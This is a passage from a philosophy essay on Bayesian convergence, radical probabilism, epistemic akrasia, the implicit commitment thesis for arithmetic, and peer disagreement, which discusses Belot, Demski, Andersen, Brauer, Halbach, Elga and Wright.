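In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot extends the point from calibration to finding the truth. An agent sees a sequence of bits one at a time and must judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, which no finite amount of data can settle. Suppose the agent is open-minded, so that whatever it has seen, some further data would bring its credence in "periodic" to 0.5 or above and other data would bring it below 0.5. Then someone can choose bits that move its credence back and forth across 0.5 forever. Belot shows that topologically typical sequences have this effect, yet the agent is certain in advance that it will not see one. He objects that Bayesianism requires rational agents to have this certainty, even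 when they know how many sequences would defeat them.

Belot considers two replies. One is to dismiss the troublesome sequences as far-fetched sceptical scenarios, but he answers that they are ordinary possibilities the agent has chosen to consider. The other is to forbid open-minded priors for such problems. He thinks it strange to require that some finite amount of data would settle the question for good, and every prior would still face the calibration problem.

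Kadane, Schervish and colleagues argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that his topological standard of typicality defeats itself, because it would require extreme prior credences about matters such as long-run frequencies. For example, the sequences in which the frequency of heads settles at 1/2 form a meagre set, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1 (Zaffora Blando 2024, *Pride and Probability*). Anyone who took meagre sets to be improbable would have to expect that a fair coin's frequency of heads would not settle at 1/2. Kadane and colleagues propose instead that scientists are modest if new evidence can resolve their disagreements.

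Another response is to change the axioms. The convergence theorems use countable additivity, which extends the rule for adding the credences of exclusive possibilities to infinite lists. Zaffora Blando reports that Adam Elga, as well as Nielsen and Stewart in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, require the rule only for finite lists. An agent can then give positive credence to its own failure. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) replies that such credences are deceptive rather than modest. Zaffora Blando keeps the standard axioms and asks how often the problem arises. For several natural classes of questions, success is typical in Belot's sense as well as certain by the agent's credences, but every sufficiently complex class includes questions for which success is not typical.

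The objection to topology seems right, since a set's topological size is a poor guide to its probability. Belot has not shown that Bayesians will probably fail. Dawid's point still holds because it does not depend on topology. Every coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run, including those who will not be, so this certainty is not evidence of calibration. The philosopher Brian Skyrms defends the certainty by arguing that the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, so the agent does believe that the bad sequences will not occur. This explains why the agent cannot coherently doubt its success, but it gives nobody else a reason to share the agent's confidence.

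### Radical probabilism

Demski prefers to keep the probability axioms and allow other kinds of update. He takes this view from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who called it *radical probabilism*. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* explains that Jeffrey denied that only learning certainties can justify a change of belief. He also denied that inquiry has an ideal, unbiased starting point.

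There is a Dutch book argument for conditionalisation as well as for probabilism, but it assumes that the bookmaker knows in advance how the agent will update. Losing money to someone with better information does not show that an agent is irrational. Demski thinks the argument shows only that a *foreseeable* update must satisfy rigidity. If the agent also becomes certain of what it observes, the update must be conditionalisation.

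Jeffrey's first step was to drop the requirement of certainty. Suppose someone sees a cloth in dim light and comes to have credence 0.8 that it is red. Jeffrey's rule is:

new Cr(X) = 0.8 × old Cr(X given red) + 0.2 × old Cr(X given not red).

If the person had credence 0.9 that the cloth was their own scarf given that it was red, and 0.1 given that it was not, they now have credence 0.74 that it is their scarf. Conditionalisation is the special case in which the new credence in "red" is 1 or 0. A defender of conditionalisation would look for a more basic experience that the person is certain of, such as the signals reaching the brain. Jeffrey doubted that such certainty exists at any stage of perception.

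The next step is to give up rigidity too. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues for giving it up only partly, so that someone who learns that E is true may also change their mind about what makes E true. Demski allows almost any change, because someone who thinks longer can reach better conclusions in ways they did not foresee.

Some constraints remain. One is that an agent's current credence must equal the average it expects its future credence to have. Suppose that an agent has credence 0.5 in a claim today but expects, on average, to have credence 0.6 tomorrow. A bookmaker can exploit this without knowing what tomorrow's credence will be:

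1. Today the bookmaker buys from the agent, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true.
2. The bookmaker sells the agent, for $60, a second ticket that pays $100 multiplied by tomorrow's credence.
3. Tomorrow the bookmaker sells the first ticket back to the agent at the price the agent then considers fair. This is exactly what the bookmaker owes on the second ticket.

The bookmaker makes $10 whatever happens. Demski adds that credences should eventually settle down, because a bookmaker could repeatedly sell bets to someone whose credence rises and falls forever, then charge a fee to cancel them. The agent watching the fair coin would violate this requirement. Demski's proof relies on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, in which a bookmaker may risk some money. He notes that other versions of radical probabilism need other proofs.

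In Demski's imagined debate, the defender of conditionalisation objects that all this leaves the choice of updates unexplained. The defender argues that a theory of rational belief should provide guidance, and that guidance seems to require a rule. But anyone can foresee what a rule will lead to, the defender continues, so by the Dutch book argument the rule must be conditionalisation or Jeffrey's version of it. Demski answers with the example of the program. An agent can know exactly which calculation it will perform and still be unable to foresee the result, so an update can follow a rule without being predictable to the agent.

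This shows that other rules are possible but doesn't provide one. A commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* complains that radical probabilism leaves the real work to whoever designs the agent. Demski has two replies. The first is that conditionalisation doesn't explain where updates come from either, since it takes the observations as given. A designer who chooses an agent's sensors could equally choose some other kind of feedback for it to learn from. This is only partly convincing, because conditionalisation at least determines the new credences once the prior and the observations are fixed.

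The second reply is that logical induction supplies a complete procedure for updating. The commenter then asked what radical probabilism contributes if logical induction already supplies that procedure. Demski largely conceded the point, describing radical probabilism as a "gateway drug" that is easier to explain and motivates the more technical theory. He also acknowledged that radical probabilism is only "mostly" a generalisation of the Bayesian view, since it adds requirements, such as convergence, that conditionalisation does not guarantee.

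Without such a procedure, radical probabilists have to trust their own thinking. They trust a future change to their beliefs only if it results from what Demski calls a virtuous epistemic process, which excludes, in his example, taking a psychedelic pill that would alter their beliefs arbitrarily. Demski admits that people generally cannot specify what distinguishes a virtuous process from a disruptive one. The probability axioms do not specify it either, so a radical probabilist who gives up conditionalisation still depends on a tool that the remaining norms do not endorse.

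## Is an unendorsed tool a fault?

Nearly every theory tested so far relies on some tool that it does not endorse. The philosopher Frederik Andersen compares people who hold such theories to someone who acts against their own judgement. Philosophers call this weakness of will *akrasia*, and the corresponding failure in belief *epistemic akrasia*. Andersen's example is a doctor, Anandi, who has correctly worked out the dose for a patient. She then learns that someone has given her a drug that often causes errors that are hard to notice in one's own reasoning. She concludes that her belief about the dose is irrational, but keeps it anyway.

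Many philosophers think Anandi has gone wrong whether or not the dose is right. Michael Titelbaum states the reason as the *Akratic Principle*: it is never rational to hold an attitude while believing that it is rationally forbidden in one's current situation.

### Weak and strong akrasia

Andersen applies the idea to logic. A person who believes a logical theory and commits to a principle is *weakly akratic* if the theory fails to endorse the principle, and *strongly akratic* if the theory rejects it. In the inventory's four classes, strong akrasia involves a rejected tool and weak akrasia involves any tool that the theory does not endorse, so every strong case is also weak.

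The main example is an intuitionist who uses the law of excluded middle to prove results about intuitionistic logic, such as its completeness (that every valid inference has a proof). How bad this is depends on whether the intuitionist can come to endorse what the proof assumes. If the proof assumes only that 2 + 2 either equals 4 or does not, a calculation settles the question, so the intuitionist can extend the theory to endorse this instance of the law, and the akrasia disappears. An intuitionist who holds that the law has counterexamples cannot do this for a proof that needs the law in general.

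Logicians commonly study non-classical logics with classical tools, and Andersen quotes several philosophers who find this strange. Timothy Williamson, for example, asks how someone who rejects classical logic for the object language can be entitled to rely on it for the metalanguage. Intuitionists have one defence, which is that using a principle does not always commit them to it. A classical proof of completeness can show classical logicians that intuitionistic logic is in good order by their own standards, but it gives intuitionists no reason to believe the result.

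Whether weak akrasia is irrational depends on how closely a theory has to match its user's judgements. Andersen uses Michael Resnik's version of *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which the theory rejects no argument that a person is determined to keep. On a strict reading, the theory must count every such argument as valid, while on a lenient reading it must only count none as invalid. A theory that neither endorses nor rejects a tool meets only the lenient requirement.

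### The dilemma about arithmetic

The intuitionist could fix the problem by converting to classical logic, but Andersen argues that no conversion helps people who use Peano arithmetic (PA). They rely on PA's consistency, because an inconsistent theory would not help them separate truths from falsehoods. By Gödel's theorem, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA), the statement that it is consistent. They can add Con(PA) as an axiom, but they then rely on the consistency of the larger theory, which that theory cannot prove either. So they must either be agnostic about whether PA is consistent or accept an endless series of akratic states.

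The second option does not obviously violate the Akratic Principle, since being unable to prove a claim is different from believing that one should not believe it. To get an actual violation, Andersen needs a longer argument about a person S:

1. S believes PA, because arithmetic is indispensable.
2. S believes Con(PA), because the success of PA would otherwise be a miracle.
3. S believes that Con(PA) is a logical principle.
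4. S believes that PA does not prove Con(PA).
5. S believes that it is permissible to believe a logical principle only if PA proves it.
6. So S believes Con(PA), and also believes that it is forbidden to believe Con(PA).
7. So S is epistemically akratic.

Andersen suggests rejecting premise 3 or premise 5. Con(PA) is a sentence in the language of PA, but it may not be "logical" in the sense that premise 5 requires. This does not help S much, because someone can replace "logical principle" with "arithmetical claim" in both premises and run the argument again.

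Rejecting premise 5 is more convincing. Andersen objects that the premise demands something impossible, since every consistent theory with the expressive power of PA leaves some sentence unproved. Like the philosopher's claim that all correct thinking takes place within ZFC, premise 5 treats a failure to prove something as a rejection of it. PA also cannot prove premise 5, because it has no vocabulary for belief or permission. So if premise 5 is a logical principle, it forbids S to believe premise 5 itself.

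Andersen replaces this ideal with one on which a person's commitments should match what their epistemic *practice* can justify, rather than what their theory can prove. Mathematicians' practice includes proofs in stronger theories and arguments about truth, both of which support Con(PA). The new ideal is sensible but less exact than the old one. Anyone can check whether a sequence of formulas is a proof in PA, but people can disagree about what belongs to a practice and whether the practice is any good, and Andersen does not say how to settle these disagreements.

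Andersen also mentions a reason for treating the two examples differently. He suggests that a user of PA can consistently add the claim they rely on to the theory, but an intuitionist cannot. However, adding excluded middle to the rules of intuitionistic logic gives classical logic, which is consistent, so the conflict comes from the intuitionist's further view that excluded middle is not valid.

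### Does using PA commit anyone to Con(PA)?

Andersen's dilemma assumes that people who use PA commit themselves to its consistency. Many logicians accept a general form of this assumption, namely that whoever accepts a theory T is thereby committed to statements T cannot prove, such as Con(T) or the soundness schema for T. The philosopher Walter Dean, who criticises this claim, named it the *implicit commitment thesis*.

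The meanings of "committed" and "accept" vary between statements of the thesis, and both affect how plausible it is. *Reflecting on believability* (Głowacki and Łełyk, 2024) points out that Dean takes "committed" to mean that a person who accepts T is obliged to accept the further statements, while Leon Horsten takes it to mean that the person is entitled to accept them. *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* (Castaldo and Głowacki, 2024) compares the commitments of people who accept a theory as a foundation with those of people who accept it in a weaker sense, merely as an instrument. A physicist who uses a piece of mathematics because it gives correct predictions may not need to think that all of it is true.

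The thesis also fails for some theories. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, gives two examples. Presburger arithmetic, which describes addition but not multiplication, decides every sentence in its language, so that language contains nothing further to be committed to. The other example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory refutes its own consistency, so the thesis would commit anyone who accepted the theory to a contradiction. Dean excludes such theories by restricting the thesis to theories that meet certain soundness conditions. Halbach objects that the person who accepts a theory must be able to tell whether it meets the conditions, and nobody can tell in general whether a theory is sound. He would apply the thesis to unreasonable theories too, and conclude that anyone who accepts one risks being committed to a contradiction.

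The most common argument for the implicit commitment thesis is that anyone who reasons with T must presuppose that T is consistent, since anything follows from an inconsistent theory. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, finds two weaknesses in this argument. First, a theory may be inconsistent even though every proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone to carry out. All the reasoning people could actually do in that theory might still be reliable, so they need to presuppose something weaker than Con(T). Second, and more importantly, the argument shows that the practice of relying on T makes sense only if T is consistent, but it gives no evidence that T is consistent. Similarly, a person who crosses a frozen lake presupposes that the ice will hold, but crossing the lake gives them no reason to believe that it will.

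### Brauer's argument from certainty

Ethan Brauer defends the thesis for a narrower class of theories. A person has *mathematical certainty* in a claim if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. One can be mathematically certain that 1 + 1 = 2 while having philosophical doubts about whether numbers exist. A computer test with a known error rate does not provide mathematical certainty that a number is prime. Brauer's example of a theory that does provide mathematical certainty is Robinson arithmetic. Its axioms state only the simplest facts about addition, multiplication and order, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem still applies to it.

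The argument proceeds by contradiction:

1. Suppose you are mathematically certain of T's axioms, but for some sentence A you are not mathematically certain that if T proves A, then A.
2. Then there is a mathematically plausible scenario in which T proves A and A is false.
3. In any scenario where all of T's axioms hold, everything they prove holds too. So in this scenario at least one axiom fails.
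4. That is a mathematical ground for doubting T's axioms, which contradicts the supposition.

The thesis also requires that you accept T under a description of its axioms that you can grasp, and that the formula Prov directly transcribes that description. Otherwise you might be certain of every axiom without recognising that the soundness schema is about them.

The obvious objection is that step 3 looks like the claim that logic preserves truth. If so, the argument relies on a theory of truth that T does not contain, and the commitment comes from that theory. Brauer replies that scenarios are only a convenient way of talking, and that one can restate the argument in terms of doubt alone: a ground for doubting a conclusion is a ground for doubting the premises that entail it. The person who accepts T does not have to be able to give the argument, because their reasons for believing the axioms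 already support the soundness schema, whether or not they notice.

If the argument works, someone who is certain of T can also be certain of the stronger theory that results from adding the soundness schema to T, and the step can be repeated. Brauer concludes that nobody can be mathematically certain that some mechanically recognisable list of axioms yields all and only the mathematically certain claims, because the consistency of the list would be a further certain claim that the list did not yield. This resembles Gödel's remark in the Gibbs Lecture.

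The argument does not obviously extend to theories that people believe on weaker grounds, for a reason Brauer credits to an anonymous referee. Suppose that whenever someone is in a position to justifiably believe T's axioms and T proves A, they are in a position to justifiably believe A. Since nobody is ever in a position to justifiably believe that 0 = 1, nobody could justifiably believe an inconsistent theory, however good their evidence seemed. Most people would want to allow that someone could. Gottlob Frege had what looked like good reasons for the axioms on which he based arithmetic, until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

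This limits the argument's use in set theory. Brauer mentions the view that Ernst Zermelo's original axioms are certain but the axiom schema of replacement, which ZFC adds, is not. On that view, the argument gives a set theorist no reason to believe Con(ZFC).

### Theories meant to be stable

Dean's objection to the thesis is that some philosophers have good reasons for accepting exactly one theory and nothing stronger. He calls a theory *epistemically stable* if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept statements the theory cannot prove. His examples come from the philosophers of mathematics William Tait and Daniel Isaacson. *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2019) adds a third, from Edward Nelson.

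Tait argues that Primitive Recursive Arithmetic contains exactly the mathematics available to a *finitist*, who reasons only about finite objects and without appeal to infinite totalities. The finitist also accepts elementary arithmetic, a weaker theory. Adding the uniform soundness schema for elementary arithmetic to that theory is equivalent to adding all of PA's induction axioms. Some of these axioms allow one to define functions, such as the Ackermann function, that grow too fast for Primitive Recursive Arithmetic. A finitist who accepted the schema would therefore no longer be a finitist.

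Isaacson holds that PA captures the truths people can perceive directly from their grasp of the structure of the natural numbers, and that other truths of arithmetic, including Con(PA), require hidden higher-order or infinitary concepts. For example, the uniform soundness schema for PA is equivalent, over PA, to a form of induction along the ordinal ε₀, the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA proves induction along every ordinal in that sequence but not along ε₀ itself.

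Nelson distrusted even the assumption that for every number n there is a number 2^n. The usual justification is that repeated doubling produces 2^n. But this process itself takes roughly 2^n steps, so Nelson's followers consider the justification circular. Systems that meet his standards are much weaker than Primitive Recursive Arithmetic.

Nicolai and Piazza respond by weakening the thesis. They argue that whoever accepts T is committed to a *semantic core*, which consists of the usual clauses for a truth predicate and the claim that T's axioms are true. If T contains a modest amount of arithmetic, adding the core to T yields no new theorems in T's own language. So Isaacson can accept the core for PA without accepting Con(PA). Any further commitments depend on why the person accepted T. Someone with Solomon Feferman's reasons for accepting PA may be committed to its soundness schema, while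 someone with Isaacson's reasons is not.

This reconciles the two sides, but it gives up the part of the thesis that Andersen's dilemma depends on. It also means that Isaacson's follower accepts that all the axioms of PA are true but cannot accept that logical proofs lead only from truths to truths, because that claim, together with the clauses for truth, is enough to prove Con(PA). It is hard to see why someone would believe the axioms and use the rules but decline to say that the rules preserve truth.

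Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai take the opposite approach in a 2022 paper that gives axioms for the notion of commitment. They hold that commitments should not depend on how one formulates a theory. One can reformulate T so that each of its theorems, tagged with its proof, counts as an axiom. Someone committed to the truth of the axioms under every such reformulation is committed to the truth of every theorem, and the uniform soundness schema follows. A follower of Isaacson must therefore deny either that accepting a theory involves accepting its axioms as true or that commitments survive reformulation. The second seems easier to deny, since a person can find one set of axioms evident and an equivalent set obscure.

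Brauer answers Dean's two cases separately. The finitist accepts every theorem of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic, but the argument that these are all the finitist theorems uses the general notion of a function, which a finitist does not have. So the finitist cannot recognise a description of the whole theory as a description of what they accept, and does not meet the condition for being committed. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's position undermines the fully general thesis, but he thinks a slightly weaker version survives and is enough to explain why people like us may believe the soundness schema.

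### Doubts from 2026

*The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) cites the implicit commitment thesis as one of two justifications for moving from PA to PA with Con(PA), but Volker Halbach said in a March 2026 talk that he suspected implicit commitment is "a delusion".

Halbach's main argument is an example in which too much reflection turns a reasonable theory into a contradictory one. The theory starts with PA and adds a truth predicate, with clauses for "not", "and" and "every" that also apply to sentences containing the word "true". It proves no new sentences of arithmetic, and logicians would naturally use it to prove that the rules of logic are sound. We can then add the claim that everything this theory proves is true, add the same claim about the resulting theory, and so on. At each finite stage, the arithmetical sentences the theory proves are all true. But the union of these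 stages is *ω-inconsistent*, which means it proves that 0 has some property, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, but also proves that some number lacks it. Adding the claim that everything the union proves is true then produces an outright contradiction.

If the thesis were correct and commitments accumulated in this way, anyone who accepted the first theory would be committed to every sentence. One could reply that the first theory was unreasonable. Halbach asks what makes it unreasonable, since it looked harmless until the last step. He concludes that both sides need more examples and a more precise statement of the thesis.

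Halbach argues that the thesis seems obvious because people who accept a theory quickly assume that some structure satisfies it, or adopt a theory of truth for it. They piece together an informal proof of soundness, forget the additional assumptions, and credit the result to the original theory. Demski similarly describes readers who forget the technical assumptions behind a theorem. Halbach also stresses that soundness proofs are not trivial, because logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating rules of logic.

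Halbach's explanation seems right about most cases, and it is compatible with much of what Brauer defends. A person who takes PA to be true and understands what a proof is has good reason to believe Con(PA), but that reason uses notions of truth or certainty that PA does not contain. So Con(PA) should be listed in the inventory as a separate tool, and someone who accepts PA only for Isaacson's reasons can leave it out.

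### Methods that recommend a rival

A theory that leaves its own consistency open is much less troubling than one that implies we should use a different theory. David Lewis studied the second problem in a 1971 article, *Immodest Inductive Methods*. An *inductive method* takes a body of evidence and returns credences. Evidence bears on how accurate inductive methods are, so one can use a method to estimate its own accuracy and that of its rivals. Lewis called a method *immodest* if it estimates that no rival is more accurate. He argued that only immodest methods deserve complete trust, because someone who completely trusted a method that estimated a rival to be more accurate would trust the rival more, and so would not completely trust the first method.

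Lewis compared a method that fails this test to a consumer magazine that rates a competing magazine as the better buy. But passing the test proves very little. By the scoring-rule result, every coherent agent's credences pass a version of it, and some terrible methods pass too. For example, if someone always expects the future to be unlike the past, and their predictions have nearly always failed, their own method gives them a reason to expect the next one to succeed.

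The philosopher Adam Elga found a popular rule that seems to fail Lewis's test. The rule concerns disagreement with a *peer*, someone who has the same evidence as you and whom you consider as likely as you are to judge it correctly. According to one *conciliatory* view, you should both adopt the average of your credences. If your credence in rain tomorrow is 0.9 and your peer's is 0.3, you should both move to 0.6.

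Peers also disagree about this rule. Suppose you have credence 0.8 that splitting the difference is the right response to disagreement, and an equally able philosopher has credence 0.2. The rule then requires you to lower your credence in it to 0.5. If you meet another peer whose credence is 0.2, it requires you to lower yours again to 0.35, so you now think the rule is probably wrong.

Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that such views can give incoherent advice. Suppose the only alternative to splitting the difference is to keep your original credence, and that splitting the difference has lowered your confidence in that very rule, so you now have credence 0.5 in each. In the dispute about rain, splitting the difference gives 0.6 and keeping your original credence gives 0.9. If you give the two rules equal weight, you arrive at 0.75, even though splitting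 the difference requires 0.6.

Giving less weight to peers does not avoid the problem. If your credence in your rule is 0.8 and you meet three peers whose credence in it is 0.2, moving only a quarter of the way towards each peer lowers your credence to 0.65, then about 0.54, then about 0.45. In *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, Weintraub therefore treats the problem as one that many views of disagreement share to some degree.

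A defender can reply that you don't need to believe a rule to follow it. You could keep splitting the difference about rain while having credence 0.5 that this is the right thing to do, and you would not receive conflicting instructions. In Demski's terms, you would have simple belief in the rule without reflective belief. This avoids the incoherence, but you would still think your way of forming beliefs is as likely to be wrong as right, which is uncomfortably close to Anandi's position.

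### Elga's exemption

Elga's own solution is a partly conciliatory view. On this view, people should move their opinions toward those of disagreeing peers on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. You would keep your credence of 0.8 in the rule, however many peers rejected it.

The exemption looks arbitrary, since a peer's opinion about disagreement seems to be evidence just as a peer's opinion about the weather is. Elga answers with a version of Lewis's consumer magazine example. A reader complains that the magazine rates cars and toasters rigorously but always ranks itself first among consumer magazines. The editors reply that when they recommend a toaster, they present the recommendation as a good one, and they cannot do that while also claiming that a magazine with contrary recommendations is better. To be consistent, they have to rank themselves first. Elga thinks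 the same holds for any basic principle about what to believe.

The reply explains why the editors cannot rank a rival above themselves, but it does not show that their magazine is the best, and every rival's editors could say the same. The editors could also consistently decline to rate magazines at all. In the case of disagreement, consistency is a reason to exempt *some* rule from revision, but it doesn't explain why a peer's arguments against the rule carry no weight as evidence. The rule may also not be basic in the relevant sense, because its supporters argue for it at length from examples and more general principles.

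Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that Elga's defence and a different one by John Pittard both fail. Pittard thinks people split the difference out of a concern for deference, meaning that they do not want to favour their own judgement over an equally good one. He claims that this concern supports giving ground in ordinary disputes but not in disputes about disagreement. This is at least the right kind of defence, because it tries to derive the exemption from the reason for having the rule, whereas Elga derives it from the trouble the rule would otherwise cause.

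### Titelbaum on mistakes about rationality

Titelbaum offers a more general reason why a correct theory of rationality never has to give way. In a paper of 2015 he argues from the Akratic Principle that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality. The simplest case goes as follows:

1. Suppose a situation rationally requires an attitude A, but also permits the false belief that A is forbidden there.
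2. If the situation permits this belief, it permits some overall state of mind that contains it.
3. Since the situation requires A, that state also contains A.
4. So the situation permits a state that contains both A and the belief that A is forbidden, which the Akratic Principle rules out.

So no situation permits that mistake. Titelbaum uses further assumptions to extend the result to other false beliefs about what rationality requires. If he is right, and splitting the difference is the correct rule, no dispute with peers could make it rational to believe that the rule is wrong. A credence of 0.5 in the rule is a harder case, because it is not a false belief.

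The conclusion is difficult to accept when a person has good evidence of their own unreliability. In an example by Sophie Horowitz, a detective named Sam works late into the night and correctly concludes from his evidence that Lucy is the thief. His partner Alex points out that on nine of the last ten such nights his reasoning was sloppy. Philosophers divide into three groups about what Sam should think:

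| View | Should Sam still be confident that Lucy did it? | What should Sam think about his evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Steadfast | Yes | It supports her guilt |
| Conciliatory | Less than before | It may not support her guilt |
| Level-splitting | Yes | It probably does not support her guilt |

Titelbaum takes the steadfast view. Sam's evidence supports Lucy's guilt, so Sam would make a mistake about rationality if he denied this. But to Sam, this night feels just like the nine on which he was wrong. Level-splitters, including Williamson, reject the Akratic Principle and therefore Titelbaum's argument. They would allow Sam to believe that Lucy did it while thinking that his evidence probably points elsewhere.

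Titelbaum's thesis is also of limited use in checking a theory. It implies that the correct theory of rationality never makes it rational to believe that the theory is false, but it does not identify the correct theory, so supporters of an incorrect one could use the same argument to dismiss their critics. The thesis is demanding in the same way as the requirement of credence 1 in every logical truth, since it leaves no room for a reasonable person who has not yet worked out what rationality requires.

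### Grading a gap

These cases suggest three grades.

The mildest case is *silence*, where the theory does not mention the tool or cannot express it. This is not a fault in a theory that leaves room for other sources of justification, but the person who relies on the tool must still give a reason for trusting it. Silence becomes a fault only if someone claims that the theory covers all correct reasoning.

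*Rejection* is more serious, because using the tool is incorrect by the theory's own standards. Resolving the conflict requires giving up the tool, the standard, or the claim that made them conflict. The checker should find out whether the conflict comes from the theory itself or from a defender's added claim, and whether the theory can be defended without the tool.

*Self-defeat* occurs when following a theory leads a person to doubt it or to prefer a rival. A better defence of the theory does not remove the problem, because the problem arises from the theory's own advice. How serious it is depends on how often this happens and on whether the theory undermines only belief in itself or also its own use. The rule of splitting the difference fails in this way only when peers dispute the rule, as philosophers do.

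| Who relies on the tool | Tool or advice | Grade | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set theorist | ZFC is consistent | Silence | Give grounds from outside ZFC |
| A philosopher for whom ZFC covers all correct thinking | ZFC is consistent | Rejection, by an added claim | Drop the word "all" |
| An intuitionist who believes a classical proof of completeness | Excluded middle | Rejection | Find a proof that intuitionists accept |
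| A believer in splitting the difference | Give ground to peers who dispute the rule | Self-defeat | Exempt the rule, for a reason that also explains the rule |
| A Bayesian who tests whether a number is prime | Revising credences after a calculation | Rejection and self-defeat | Change the norm |

The last row shows that one gap can have two grades, rejection and self-defeat. The norm of conditionalisation forbids the revision, yet the Bayesian's own credences favour it. Dropping the word "only" from the norm would remove the rejection, but the self-defeat would remain unless the new norm also specified when a calculation should change a credence.

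## Relying on tools without a proof that they are sound

If a theory neither endorses nor rejects a tool, any reason for trusting the tool will depend on further beliefs and methods, which seem to need reasons of their own. Several philosophers reply that a person can use a tool properly without first proving it sound, but they disagree about what makes the use proper.

### The regress of justification

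Suppose a belief is justified only if another justified belief supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out how a sceptic argues from this premise that no belief is justified. The chain of reasons behind any belief must go on forever, stop somewhere, or go in a circle. The sceptic claims that an infinite chain justifies nothing, that any stopping point is arbitrary, and that a circular argument can't justify its conclusion.

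The sceptic's opponents reject different steps of the argument. Infinitists accept infinite chains. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without depending entirely on other beliefs. A coherentist could defend circular chains, but most reject the picture of chains and hold that justification belongs to a whole system of beliefs. They compare this system to a ship that its crew must repair piece by piece at sea.

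Mangum (2025), in *The Nature of Reasoning in Theology, Philosophy, and Mathematics*, represents each belief as a point, with arrows to the beliefs that support it. If a person has finitely many beliefs, anyone who follows the arrows must eventually reach a point that no arrow leaves or return to a point already visited. So every finite set of beliefs contains either an unsupported belief or a circle of support. The remaining question is when either is acceptable.

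### Wright on entitlement

In *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), the philosopher Crispin Wright defends a kind of stopping point. He calls a proposition a *cornerstone* for an area of thought if a person without warrant for it could not rationally claim warrant for any belief in that area. His example is an argument with three lines:

1. My experience is just as if I had two hands.
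2. I have two hands.
3. There is a material world.

Line 1 supports line 2 only if there is a material world that experience normally represents correctly, so the support depends on line 3. But the only evidence for line 3 seems to come from beliefs like line 2. The same pattern appears when people infer other minds from behaviour, the past from memories, or laws of nature from observed regularities.

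Wright points out that this argument shows only that nobody can get *evidence* for a cornerstone. The sceptic needs the stronger claim that nobody has any warrant for it. Wright proposes a kind of warrant that does not require evidence, which he calls *entitlement*.

One kind of entitlement belongs to what Wright calls a *cognitive project*, which consists of a question and a procedure for answering it, such as "What time is it?" and looking at a watch. A claim is a presupposition of a project if doubting the claim would commit a person to doubting that the project is worthwhile or that they can carry it out competently. According to the definition that Horsten (2021) quotes in *On Reflection*, a person is entitled to a presupposition if:

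- they have no sufficient reason to believe that it is untrue; and
- any attempt to justify it would involve further presuppositions that are no more secure.

If Demski is right about how mathematicians would react to serious doubt, the consistency of ZFC is such a presupposition.

Wright concedes, for the sake of argument, that believing something requires evidence. An entitlement is therefore a warrant to *accept* a proposition, which means roughly to think and act on the assumption that it is true. He illustrates how this can be rational with a starving castaway who finds strange fruit and has no idea whether it is edible. Eating it is a dominant strategy, because the castaway survives if the fruit is edible and does no worse than starve if it is not.

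For Wright, a person accepts a claim only if they do not disbelieve it and are disposed to do whatever would be rational if they believed it. Acting as if the claim might be true is not enough. For example, an air passenger who takes free accident insurance does not thereby accept that the plane will crash, because someone who believed that would refuse to board.

Wright applies the castaway's reasoning to induction, following the philosopher Hans Reichenbach:

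1. People need reliable expectations about the future.
2. If nature is uniform, induction is the most effective way to form them.
3. If nature is not uniform, no other method will do better.
4. So using induction is a dominant strategy.
5. There is no reason to believe that nature is not uniform.
6. So people are entitled to accept that nature is uniform.

If a clairvoyant regularly succeeded in a disorderly world, people could discover this by induction, so the possibility of such a clairvoyant is not a counterexample to premise 3. More seriously, the argument gives nobody a reason to expect induction to succeed. Wright acknowledges that a person could apparently accept the whole argument and remain deeply pessimistic about induction.

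The account also implies, awkwardly, that a person can have evidence that they have hands but no evidence that there is a material world, even though the first claim entails the second. Wright accepts this, and argues that the principle people care about concerns warrant in general, which includes entitlement as well as evidence. He also recognises a risk he calls "leaching", which is that if the cornerstones rest on mere entitlement, the beliefs that depend on them may have no better support.

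Entitlement may also be the wrong kind of warrant for a theory of rational belief. Jenkins (2007), in *Entitlement and rationality*, examines several arguments that entitlement makes acceptance epistemically rational and concludes that none succeeds. Pedersen (2009), in *Entitlement, value and rationality*, considers the reply that trusting an entitled proposition is a dominant strategy, so there are epistemic reasons to do it. Even if this reply works, it supports trusting ZFC without making ZFC any more likely to be consistent.

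### Horsten on reflection

Leon Horsten thinks reflection can turn this kind of trust into belief, and even knowledge. He imagines a mathematician who fully and justifiably believes the axioms of PA but has never asked whether PA is consistent. He assumes that PA is true and that her justification for the axioms does not extend to Con(PA). She already relies on PA's consistency, and she meets Wright's two conditions for being entitled to do so. She then reflects in three stages.

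1. She notices that she believes the basic axioms and would accept any instance of PA's induction principle, whatever formula it contained. Using induction on proofs, she concludes that she is disposed to believe everything PA proves.
2. She realises that her commitment to PA would collapse if she derived a contradiction in it. She can now either weaken her commitment or form the belief that PA is consistent.
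3. She codes proofs as numbers and shows that the formula Prov correctly describes provability in PA. Her belief that PA is consistent then becomes a belief in the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

Horsten argues that if she keeps her full commitment at stage 2, she must believe that PA is consistent, because it would be irrational to give each axiom the highest degree of belief while allowing that the axioms might fail together.

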